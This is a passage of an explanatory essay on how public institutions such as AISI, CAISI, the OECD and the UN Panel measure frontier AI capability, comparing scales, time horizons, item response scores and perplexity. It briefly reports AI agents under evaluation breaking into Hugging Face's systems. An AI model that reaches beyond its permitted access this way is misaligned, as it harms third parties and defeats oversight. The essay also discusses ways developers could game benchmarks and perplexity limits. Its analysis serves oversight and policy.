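# How to design public institutions that regularly measure frontier AI capability

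## The public bodies that measure AI capability and the older institutions they can learn from

Several governments and international organisations now measure the capabilities of the most advanced artificial intelligence and publish at least some of their findings. A measuring body is a standing public institution that does this repeatedly. The oldest, Britain's AI Security Institute, was set up only in November 2023, but older institutions have faced many of the same problems. Statistical agencies, the organisations that run large school assessments and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) have spent decades learning how to produce findings that people with opposed interests will accept, and have sometimes failed publicly.

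The models being measured are frontier models, meaning those among the most capable AI models in existence at the time. A model that counts as frontier in spring may be well behind by winter. The most common instrument is a benchmark, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls "essentially a standardized test for AI." The benchmark in that article, DualChem, was developed with the US government by Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems. It has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same knowledge can help or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally got about half the questions right. The best got about 67%.

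A capability evaluation is any test of what a model can do. Some are benchmarks, while others have a model try to break into a practice computer network, or compare how well novices do a task with and without a model's help (evaluators call the difference "uplift"). These evaluations do not measure how people actually use a model or whether it is safe, though capability and safety are easy to confuse. DualChem's 67% is a capability result. Scale also found that models mostly went on answering even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous, which is a finding about safeguards. Capability and safeguards can distort each other's results, because a model that refuses a question scores the same zero as one that does not know the answer. Developers therefore often give government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements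 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Companies already publish scores for their own models, usually on the day of release. One argument for having a public body measure them too is that companies have an interest in the results. A company chooses which tests to report. It also controls the elicitation, which is the effort put into drawing out a model's best performance through tools, prompts and computing budget, so two companies' scores on the same test may reflect quite different effort. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments also need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, learning the test and not the skill. Fenkell's company sells such tests, but the US standards agency NIST has moved in the same direction. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST programme that grades models on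 exclusive data.

To my mind the better argument would be the questions that companies have little reason to ask.

The AI Security Institute has measured how soon hacking skills reach models that anyone can download. Recent downloadable models performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, while the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A government could use this measurement when deciding how fast hospitals must patch their software.

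Non-profit testers could do this work, and some are good at it, but they too need a company's permission to access an unreleased model, and nobody can oblige them to repeat a measurement the next year. Governments have their own biases. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives transparency and public understanding as reasons for publishing test results, but also lists "visible proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development" among the benefits. This publicity aim could conflict with impartial measurement.

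### Bodies that run tests

**The AI Security Institute (AISI).** The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, redistributed that department's work and assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). No law entitles AISI to see a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it relies on the companies' goodwill.

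AISI has more than 100 technical staff, who test models before and after release for skill in hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, the strength of their safeguards and their influence on people. It publishes findings on single topics when they are ready, and in December 2025 it summarised two years of testing in its first Frontier AI Trends Report. At the end of 2026 it is highly regarded, but its access to new models is not secure. In the autumn the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and access resumed only after 17 days. AISI was testing the latest generation of models by 12 October, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

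**The US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI).** The American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 NIST (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was turning it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The federal government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill explains in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026), so the new name does not signal a new interest in superhuman machines. The centre's assessments up to the summer of 2026 carry the name CAISI, which is still more convenient for discussing its record.

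CAISI takes its mandate from the commerce secretary and gets its models through voluntary agreements, most recently with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its focus as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, along with comparisons of American and foreign systems. According to the page, this small office also advocates for the industry it evaluates, since it is industry's main point of contact in government and is meant to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

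The US centre has no fixed reporting calendar, and its position in December 2026 is weak. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reported that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. It still publishes some material. On 24 November it asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which gives guidance on how to measure rather than a model's results.

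**The EU AI Office.** The European Commission set up this office within its technology directorate in early 2024. It has the strongest legal basis of the three. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through outside experts, and fine companies that refuse. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers, which are meant for checking compliance and investigating serious risks. The Act does not require the Office to repeat the same measurements each year and publish them, so at the end of 2026 the Office is a regulator that can test models and could become a regular measuring body.

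### Bodies that assess other people's evidence

**The OECD AI Capability Indicators.** The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and its AI and the Future of Skills team released the indicators on 3 June 2025. The indicators fall under the OECD's general mandate and are not binding. Over five years, the team and more than 50 outside experts built scales for nine human abilities, from language to manipulating objects. Each scale has five levels, and the experts use published evidence to rate current AI on it. At release, the OECD rated AI between levels 2 and 3 across the scales.

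The OECD released the indicators in beta and planned a first full version once it had gathered feedback and worked out a protocol for updates. In early 2026, its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still described them as beta and named two priorities for the year: keeping the indicators up to date and linking them to the tasks that make up jobs. For the second, the OECD (2026) used the same nine scales to measure how exposed different occupations are to AI. There is less evidence of a regular update schedule, and without one the indicators describe AI capability only as of mid-2025.

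The **International AI Safety Report** reviews the science on AI capabilities, risks and ways of managing those risks. Governments commissioned it at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, without a treaty or statute. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and AISI houses its secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates between them. Eight months after the 2026 edition came out, AISI reported that it was testing that autumn's generation of models, so by December the edition's account of the frontier needs supplementing.

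**The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.** The General Assembly created the Panel by resolution on 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) directs the Panel to synthesise and analyse existing research in an annual report, which should inform policy without prescribing it, and in thematic briefs as needed. The Panel does not cover military AI. It published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, and its next annual report is due to inform a UN meeting in May 2027.

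The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief in September, on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. UN staff support the Panel, but its findings don't need UN approval, according to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio co-chairs the Panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report, so agreement between the Panel and the report is weaker confirmation than it looks.

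Running tests and assessing evidence have different requirements. AISI needs engineers, computing power, secret test questions and, above all, access to the models. Without a model it has nothing to report on, as the 17 days in the autumn showed. The UN Panel could keep working through such an interruption because it depends on well-chosen experts, careful review and good published studies, though it inherits any faults in those studies. The OECD indicators work the same way, although CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* reports plans for new benchmark tests and formal expert surveys, which would move the OECD towards producing its own evidence.

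When CAISI stops publishing, Americans lose a source of information about their own industry, and the OECD and the UN Panel lose evidence they cannot replace.

### Statistical agencies, school tests and the IPCC

Statistical agencies, such as Britain's Office for National Statistics and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, publish figures at regular intervals whether or not they suit the government that pays for them. A public body that measures AI capability hopes to do much the same. Official statisticians also have written rules, the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the UN Statistical Commission adopted in 1994 and the General Assembly endorsed in 2014.

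Under the ten principles, an agency should produce statistics of practical use and give everyone equal access to them. It should choose its methods on professional grounds, explain its sources and methods, and comment publicly when someone misuses its figures. It should weigh quality, cost and the burden on respondents when choosing sources, and keep data about individual people and firms confidential. The laws it works under should be public. The remaining principles concern coordination within a country, common international standards and cooperation between countries.

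Most of this applies readily to AI, but the usual method of protecting confidentiality does not. Agencies protect a firm by combining its answers with those of thousands of others and publishing the total. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a total cannot hide a developer's answers. Firms in many countries are also legally required to answer official surveys, while AISI and CAISI rely on voluntary cooperation.

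The largest difference from economic statistics is that AI developers can tailor what is being measured to the test. Inflation figures affect wages and markets, but shopkeepers do not reprice the goods in the statisticians' basket to improve the index. An AI developer can train a model on the test itself, on very similar questions, or on public discussions of the answers, and the model's score then rises faster than its skill. Some of this happens unintentionally, because developers train models on much of the public internet, which includes published tests.

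School assessments are a closer parallel to AI testing, because they also involve setting questions and scoring answers. The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) has tested samples of 15-year-olds in dozens of countries since 2000, usually every three years. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American pupils since 1969. Both programmes have long experience of keeping questions secret, replacing them, and putting results from different years on one scale. The OECD cites its work on international skill assessments as a reason it should lead in assessing AI. The parallel is imperfect, because the OECD tests pupils directly for PISA but bases its AI indicators on other people's tests.

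Pupils also have little to gain from cheating on PISA or NAEP, because each answers only part of the question pool and nobody receives an individual score. But a frontier model gets a score with its maker's name attached, and customers and investors read it. The range of reading ability among 15-year-olds also shifts slowly from one decade to the next, so a well-made scale lasts, whereas AI models can go from the bottom of a test to the top within a year or two.

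The IPCC resembles the UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and it does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists assess the published literature, and governments approve the summary line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* treats climate as a precedent for the AI panel and describes a balance between giving governments assessments attuned to political realities and giving scientists the freedom from political influence they need to produce credible ones.

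Much of the evidence on climate comes from universities and public agencies that publish their data, while the company that built a frontier model often holds the best evidence about it. AI also changes too quickly for the IPCC's schedule of five to seven years for a full cycle of reports. A cycle that began before ChatGPT was released might only now be ending.

### Credible and useful

Two standards allow us to compare such different institutions. A result is credible if outsiders have reason to believe it, which is a separate question from whether it is correct. CAISI's unpublished evaluations may be excellent, but a foreign government, a rival company or a voter cannot tell. Outsiders can have reason to believe a result if the institution publishes its methods, is independent, has its work reviewed by people with no stake in the answer, or has a record of correcting its mistakes.

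A result is useful if it arrives in time and officials can base a decision on it. They can base one on AISI's figure of four to seven months for downloadable models, because it gives them a rough period in which to prepare. A rating of "level 2" for an ability is less useful to a security official, though it may help an education ministry plan a curriculum over ten years.

The standards conflict, mostly over timing. The UN Panel's preliminary report warns that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident within months of the event, in time for a gathering of world leaders, by releasing an advance unedited version.

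AISI faced the same choice in November 2026, when its directors wrote to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They concluded that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. The letter was very useful because it gave the head of government a plain statement while there was still something to decide. Its credibility is harder to judge, because the statement is a forecast that no single test could establish. Outsiders have to rely on AISI's published measurements and on how far they trust the directors.

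## What to measure and on what scale

A measuring body has to choose a unit for its results. The simplest is the share of questions a model gets right, such as the best model's 67% on DualChem. But a percentage depends on how hard the questions are, so 67% on one test means something different from 67% on another. Scores also can't exceed 100%, however much better the next model is.

Three organisations have tried other units. The OECD sorts AI into levels by comparing it with human abilities. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, reports the length of the tasks a model can complete. CAISI combines the results of many tests into one score for overall ability.

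### Five levels of human ability

The OECD's nine scales cover language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. The OECD also drafted a scale for consciousness but left it out of the release. On each scale, level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability.

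Ideally, each scale would be based on formal tests that both people and AI systems take. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* reports that in many areas no such tests exist. Its expert groups therefore used the evidence they could find, including benchmarks, competitions and studies of single systems, and filled the gaps with their own judgement. Many middle levels have standard benchmarks, but for the higher levels the experts gave estimates even where they had no solid measurements. They also had much more evidence for language and vision, which researchers have tested for decades, than for social interaction or creativity.

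The OECD's language scale is therefore one of the best supported. It divides language ability into six dimensions: the meaning carried by words, grammar and style; the forms of language a system handles, such as speech and text; the number of languages; and the abilities to draw on knowledge, reason and learn. Researchers usually divide the field into roughly 40 types of task, such as translation and question answering. The scale's developers sampled half of these, looked at one or more major benchmarks for each, and matched current performance to a level. The five levels are roughly as follows.

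| Level | What the AI system can do | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords in one language, following rules that people wrote | Keyword web search |
| 2 | Produces grammatical text in major languages, with basic problem solving | Parsing sentences |
| 3 | Reliably gets meaning right, with some logic and social reasoning | Scoring essays |
| 4 | Interprets context, draws on web-scale knowledge and handles some rarer languages | Dialogue |
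| 5 | Catches tone and humour, thinks critically and keeps learning as it works | Describing video |

The most advanced systems were large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They held a great deal of knowledge and worked in many languages, but they reasoned poorly, made up facts ("hallucination") and could not keep learning after training. The experts placed them on the border between levels 2 and 3 and rated them 3.

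Whether that was right depends on the rule for awarding a level, and the OECD has published two versions. In *Constructing a framework*, a rating is the highest level at which AI performs in a "robust and reliable" way, and it means that AI can reproduce all aspects of the capability up to that level. In the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, a system needs to consistently show only "most aspects" of a level. The language models were rated 3 under the second rule, but their weak reasoning would probably have kept them at 2 under the first. Neither chapter gives a success rate that counts as reliable, so another group of experts could defend a different rating from the same evidence.

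Each rating also describes the best AI of any kind, so no single existing system matches all nine ratings. This can mislead a reader who thinks of AI as a chatbot. AI gets a 3 for creativity because of AlphaZero, a Google system that found surprising strategies in board games, while the OECD considers language models typical level 2 systems. AI gets a 2 for problem solving because of older planning and logic software. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* puts language models at level 1 for problem solving because they were brittle and hallucinated.

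In late 2024, 25 researchers from AI, psychology and education reviewed the indicators. Some assessed the whole framework, while others assessed a single scale in their own field. After this review, the OECD listed several limitations besides the shortage of tests, including missing capabilities, overlaps between the scales, inconsistent use of benchmarks, no treatment of several AI agents working together, and no process for regular updates. Perhaps the most damaging limitation is that some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert.

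The OECD's nine scales use different standards, so it is unsafe to compare a 3 in one domain with a 3 in another. For example, hallucination disappears only at level 5 on the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, while the metacognition scale expects AI to evaluate knowledge critically at level 3. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to harmonise the scales, and until it does, an average of the nine ratings would mean very little.

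A minister can still learn something from the descriptions of each level. For manipulation, level 2 means a robot arm in a tightly controlled factory, and level 3 means a robot that copes with moderate clutter and objects of varying shape and weight. A labour minister can see from this why warehouse jobs might change before jobs in people's homes. The overall finding that AI stood at levels 2 and 3 is much less informative, because the scales put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones. The OECD itself calls the clustering an indirect consequence of that design.

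The OECD expects the scales to last because human abilities, such as "everything a person can do with language", stay roughly the same over time, while a test designed for AI can stop being useful within a year. The scales stop at human performance, and the OECD has left anything beyond it for later. It would add new levels only for AI that does things no human can, not for AI that does human tasks faster or more accurately.

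The scale may mislead well before level 5. A system moves up only when it has most or all of the abilities in the next description, and AI does not improve evenly. A model could become better than any human expert at one kind of problem solving, and quite dangerous as a result, but still be rated 2 or 3 because of its weak grasp of social situations. An education ministry could accept that limitation, but a security ministry relying on the rating would miss the danger it most needed to know about.

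### The time horizon

METR's measure has a more familiar unit, the hour. The testers assemble tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software, and time skilled people doing them. They then have a model try each task, usually several times, and look at how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A logistic curve, which slopes down smoothly from near certainty to near zero, summarises the pattern:

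P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human expert, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, every doubling of task length counts equally, whether from one minute to two or from one hour to two. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half, which is why h is called the 50% time horizon.

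The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. An 80% chance of success is odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is the task length t at which β(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 0.69. Dividing 1.39 by 0.69 gives two, so the 80% horizon is four hours halved twice, or one hour. The model would succeed on about a third of eight-hour tasks. It would have a 99% chance of success only on tasks that take an expert less than two and a half minutes.

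Now suppose a second model has the same four-hour 50% horizon but a β of 1.39, which gives it an 80% horizon of two hours. Reporting only the 50% figure would make the models look equal, although the second can complete tasks twice as long with 80% reliability.

A minister can understand a time horizon without training in statistics and can follow its growth from year to year (AISI reports how quickly it doubles for hacking tasks). But it is easy to read too much into it. The hours are how long the tasks take a human, and the model may need only minutes. A four-hour horizon on software tasks with clear instructions and automatic marking also does not mean that AI can do half of all four-hour jobs, because much office work depends on knowing colleagues or working out what the boss wants, and such tasks are hard to put in a test. The 99% figure needs particular caution because it depends on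 the far end of the curve, where a few badly designed tasks can change the result.

The formula has no upper limit, but the tasks only go up to a certain length. If the longest task takes an expert 16 hours and a model completes nearly everything, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops to half. The estimate then depends on a handful of tasks, or is longer than any of them. An honest report would give only a lower bound, "at least 16 hours". Longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive. To time a task that takes a month, a measuring body has to pay a skilled person for a month, and preferably several people, because experts vary a lot in speed.

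### A single score for ability

CAISI's method comes from educational testing, where it goes by the name of item response theory. School assessments such as PISA and NAEP use it to put pupils who answered different questions on one scale. In its general two-parameter form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The model's ability is θ (theta) and the question's difficulty is b. The slope a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a question has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of getting it right, a model with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance, and one with an ability of 3 has an 88% chance. If the slope were 2, the model with an ability of 2 would also have an 88% chance, because a steeper slope increases the effect of the same gap between ability and difficulty.

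Nobody observes a model's ability or a question's difficulty directly, so statisticians call the ability "latent". A computer estimates both by searching for the values that best fit the whole record of right and wrong answers. A question that only the strongest models get right receives a high difficulty estimate, and a model that answers difficult questions correctly receives a high ability estimate.

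CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applied this to a Chinese model that anyone can download. The US centre fixed the slope at 1 for every question, saying that this version is simple and predicts results well. It fitted the scale to 15 benchmarks and 35 models, then rescaled the scores so that a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model with a 50% chance of success on a task would have a 91% chance after gaining 400 points and a 99% chance after gaining 800.

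This is nearly the same curve as METR's. The important difference is that METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to do it, whereas CAISI infers difficulty from the models' own answers. CAISI's method is cheaper and works for questions that nobody has timed. It can also estimate a score from only part of a test, as CAISI did for one hacking score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model. But the resulting number doesn't correspond to anything outside the tests, so a minister couldn't tell whether 400 points is a lot.

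CAISI avoided this problem by comparing release dates. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. A minister can use an estimate that a model is six months behind. CAISI's evaluation also gave outsiders a check on the developer's claims. Z.ai had placed its model's coding between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had built itself.

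A single score assumes that one kind of ability lies behind all the answers, but CAISI's results don't fit that assumption well. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Opus 4.8 scored 38%. On a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70% and Opus 4.8 scored 48%. No single number for each model can reproduce both gaps. CAISI reduces the problem by fitting a separate scale for hacking, on which GLM-5.2 matched a model only four months older. The choice of tests still partly determines what "overall" means. For example, adding several mathematics tests would raise the overall scores of models that are good at mathematics.

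In principle the scale has no upper limit, but in practice it needs questions that the best models still get wrong. In CAISI's table, five models scored between 95% and 100% on all three mathematics tests, so those tests hardly separate them. GPT-5.5 got every question right on one of them. A perfect score shows that a model's ability lies above some point but not how far above, and if a model answered every question on every test correctly, its best-fitting ability estimate would be infinite. The same five models scored from 42% to 80% on CAISI's private software test, and the scale now relies mostly on tests like that one to separate them.

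The choice of scale can also affect how much progress appears to have sped up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score on this index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% that October. A government would struggle to tell which figure was more accurate without knowing how each scale was built.

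### Best performance and dependable performance

Under any of these scales, the measuring body has to decide whether to measure what a model can do at its best or what it does every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the two can differ. The researchers, all at Google, wrote questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the final 544 questions into 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants, and tested 18 models on them.

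Each model answered every question six times. The ordinary score is the share of those answers that were right. The strict score takes the chance that four tries drawn from the six would all be correct, and multiplies the chances for the four questions in a family. A model that answers three of the questions correctly every time and gets the fourth wrong once has 23 correct answers out of 24, an ordinary score of 96%. But only 5 of the 15 ways of drawing four tries from six avoid the wrong answer, so its strict score for that family is 33%.

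The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. On the strict score, which requires 16 correct answers in a row, they averaged 86%, and the weakest of the 18 models did far worse. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 answers right in a row only about 61% of the time, so the errors must cluster in particular questions. Many of these are visual, since visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. This is fairly good news for users, because a known weakness is easier to plan around than random failure.

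Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in their trial group had got wrong, so these figures do not show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Individual people got 91% of the original questions right, below the best models' score on a single try. Bored people make mistakes too, but each person answered a question only once, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

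Which kind of performance to report depends on the decision. An attacker can keep trying to break into a network, and a method that works one time in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. For national security, the model's best performance matters most, so CAISI measured the American models' capabilities with some of their safeguards switched off. An office that sends out 10,000 benefit letters needs to know how often the model is wrong, because even a model that is right 97% of the time would send 300 families a wrong letter.

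The OECD's "robust and reliable" standard suits the needs of the benefits office. The OECD's experts could give a model a low rating for an ability that CAISI's testers found alarming, and both could be right. A measuring body that serves several ministries should publish both figures and the number of attempts each model had. METR's 50% and 80% horizons come close to this with almost no extra testing, since both come from the same test runs.

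### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that needs no exam questions at all. Before a language model learns to follow instructions, it goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text (a "token", often part of a word) in an enormous body of writing. Perplexity measures how well it predicts:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

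where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model always gives the right token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as though it were guessing among ten equally likely options. Lower is better. Researchers often quote the logarithm of perplexity instead, and call it the pretraining loss.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most of a model's skills draw on its general ability to predict, so progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. He published OpenAI's own figures and suggested that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI's leaders,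 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea of agreed limits on 30 November, with safeguards required before each step up.

Perplexity is attractive to a measuring body because it has kept falling smoothly while one benchmark after another has stopped being useful, and because it can be measured before a model is finished.

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and several objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn by trial and reward to solve problems and write code. The omission is large, since two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but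 capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Kaplan also objected that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

A company might also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite and it would pass any limit on how low perplexity may go. Auditors would spot this trick at once, but catching subtler ones might require people who can read a company's training code and data. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as part of a wider set of limits, and think an outside party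 could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for testing every company's models.

Pachocki had already named some of the difficulties, including the missing second stage of training and comparing companies. He also pointed out that perplexity is far removed from the evaluations people act on, and that nobody knows its floor, which exists because even a perfect predictor could not guess every next word. Nobody can therefore say how close today's models are to that floor.

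The worries about gaming, and about what companies would do instead of pretraining, are less serious if a public body only monitors perplexity rather than limiting it, because a company has little reason to disguise a figure that triggers nothing. But a body that relied on perplexity would still have reported almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3, which differed greatly in what they could do. A minister who learned that perplexity had fallen from 6 to 5 would also not know whether to patch the hospitals' computers. Perplexity would make a good supporting measurement alongside direct tests, to show what may be coming.

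### From ratings to occupations

The OECD has gone furthest in turning a capability scale into a tool a ministry might use. Its AI Exposure Measure, published in 2026, uses the nine ratings to estimate how close AI comes to meeting the demands of each occupation. Analysts link the indicators to descriptions of occupations and their tasks, an approach the OECD outlined when it released the scales, and then calculate an AI Capability Gap index. A small gap means that current AI is close to what the job requires. The measure covers roughly 900 occupations, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but LPL’s chief economist sees potential* (2026).

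The gap between AI capabilities and job requirements is smallest in routine information processing and administrative work. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* names office and administrative support as the closest match. The gap is largest in work that needs judgement in context, understanding of other people and responsibility for complex decisions. The OECD intends the measure to help assess effects on work and education over the next 5 to 10 years, and a ministry could use it to decide which training courses to pay for.

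Every error in the ratings carries over into the list. Suppose, for simplicity, that the gap is the number of levels by which AI falls short of what a job needs. If a job needs level 3 in language and level 4 in problem solving, and experts rate AI at 3 and 2, the gap is 2. If they should have rated AI's problem solving at 3, the true gap is 1. The same mistake affects every occupation that needs problem solving above level 2, so averaging over 900 occupations doesn't remove it. The ranking is more reliable than the gaps, because a mistake that moves many jobs in the same direction may still leave clerks ahead of managers.

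Because the ratings combine the abilities of different AI systems, they can also overstate a job's exposure. A job that needs both language and creativity looks exposed because AI is rated 3 in each. But the language rating comes from a chatbot and the creativity rating from a board-game program, and no employer can buy a system that combines them. The OECD could test how much this matters by recalculating the index for language models alone, which it already rates separately in several domains.

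Readers can also misinterpret the results. The OECD describes potential exposure, and cautions that actual effects will depend on adoption, regulation, how organisations change and what societies choose. InvestmentNews reported that the OECD had identified the workers at most immediate risk of displacement, and that for much of the clerical workforce the risk was "now", but a small gap does not show that displacement is imminent. It will take years to learn whether the occupations with the smallest gaps changed the most, and the OECD can find out only if it keeps each year's index and later compares it with what employers did.

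## Keeping results comparable from one round to the next

In 1987 the staff of NAEP, the American school survey, could not explain the results of the previous year's reading test. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) described a substantial fall since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds and a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. It is hard to think of a change in a country's schools that would do this in two years. NAEP delayed the results by at least four months while it looked for the cause. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that these were apparently the first abnormal results in the survey's 18 years.

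NAEP's designers had made several changes at once, which Messick (1985) set out in *The 1986 NAEP Design*. They had redefined which pupils belonged to each age group, moved testing from three points in the school year to a single period in spring, and included four subjects. Pupils still answered reading questions from 1984, but in different booklets and with different timing. Most members of an expert panel blamed the redesign, and thought it might have hurt poorer students in particular. One member, Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, disagreed and argued that the declines were real (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*).

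NAEP tested pupils again in 1988 to settle the matter. In *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988. The large falls probably came from asking the old questions in a new context. Chall may therefore have been partly right, since a small decline remained, and the improvement among 13-year-olds had disappeared. But the researchers still did not fully understand the 1986 results, and NAEP again left them out of its trend report, so the series lost a round of testing.

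Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, quoted the rule the researchers drew from this: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also advised NAEP to use new questions for long-term trends only after those questions had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

Context can affect test scores a great deal even when the questions stay the same. PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, randomly assigns some pupils to take reading in the first hour and others in the second. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* reports an average gap of more than 10 points between the two groups across 35 countries. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* estimates that pupils of that age gain about 20 points in a year of schooling, so moving the reading test by an hour can change scores by about as much as half a year of schooling.

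The gap has not distorted PISA's trend, however, because it has stayed about the same size from round to round. A constant distortion disappears when analysts subtract one round's result from another's. The OECD could therefore rule out tiredness as the main reason reading scores have fallen since 2018. NAEP's redesign did more damage because it distorted only one round.

### Linking an old measure to a new one

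Nobody can follow NAEP's rule for ever. Test questions leak, and the best AI models can outgrow a test within a year or two. A measuring body that has to change its measure needs an overlap, meaning models, test items or experts that the old and new rounds have in common. It can then use the overlap to put new results on the old scale, which statisticians call linking:

linked value = new value × (old value / new value in the overlap period)

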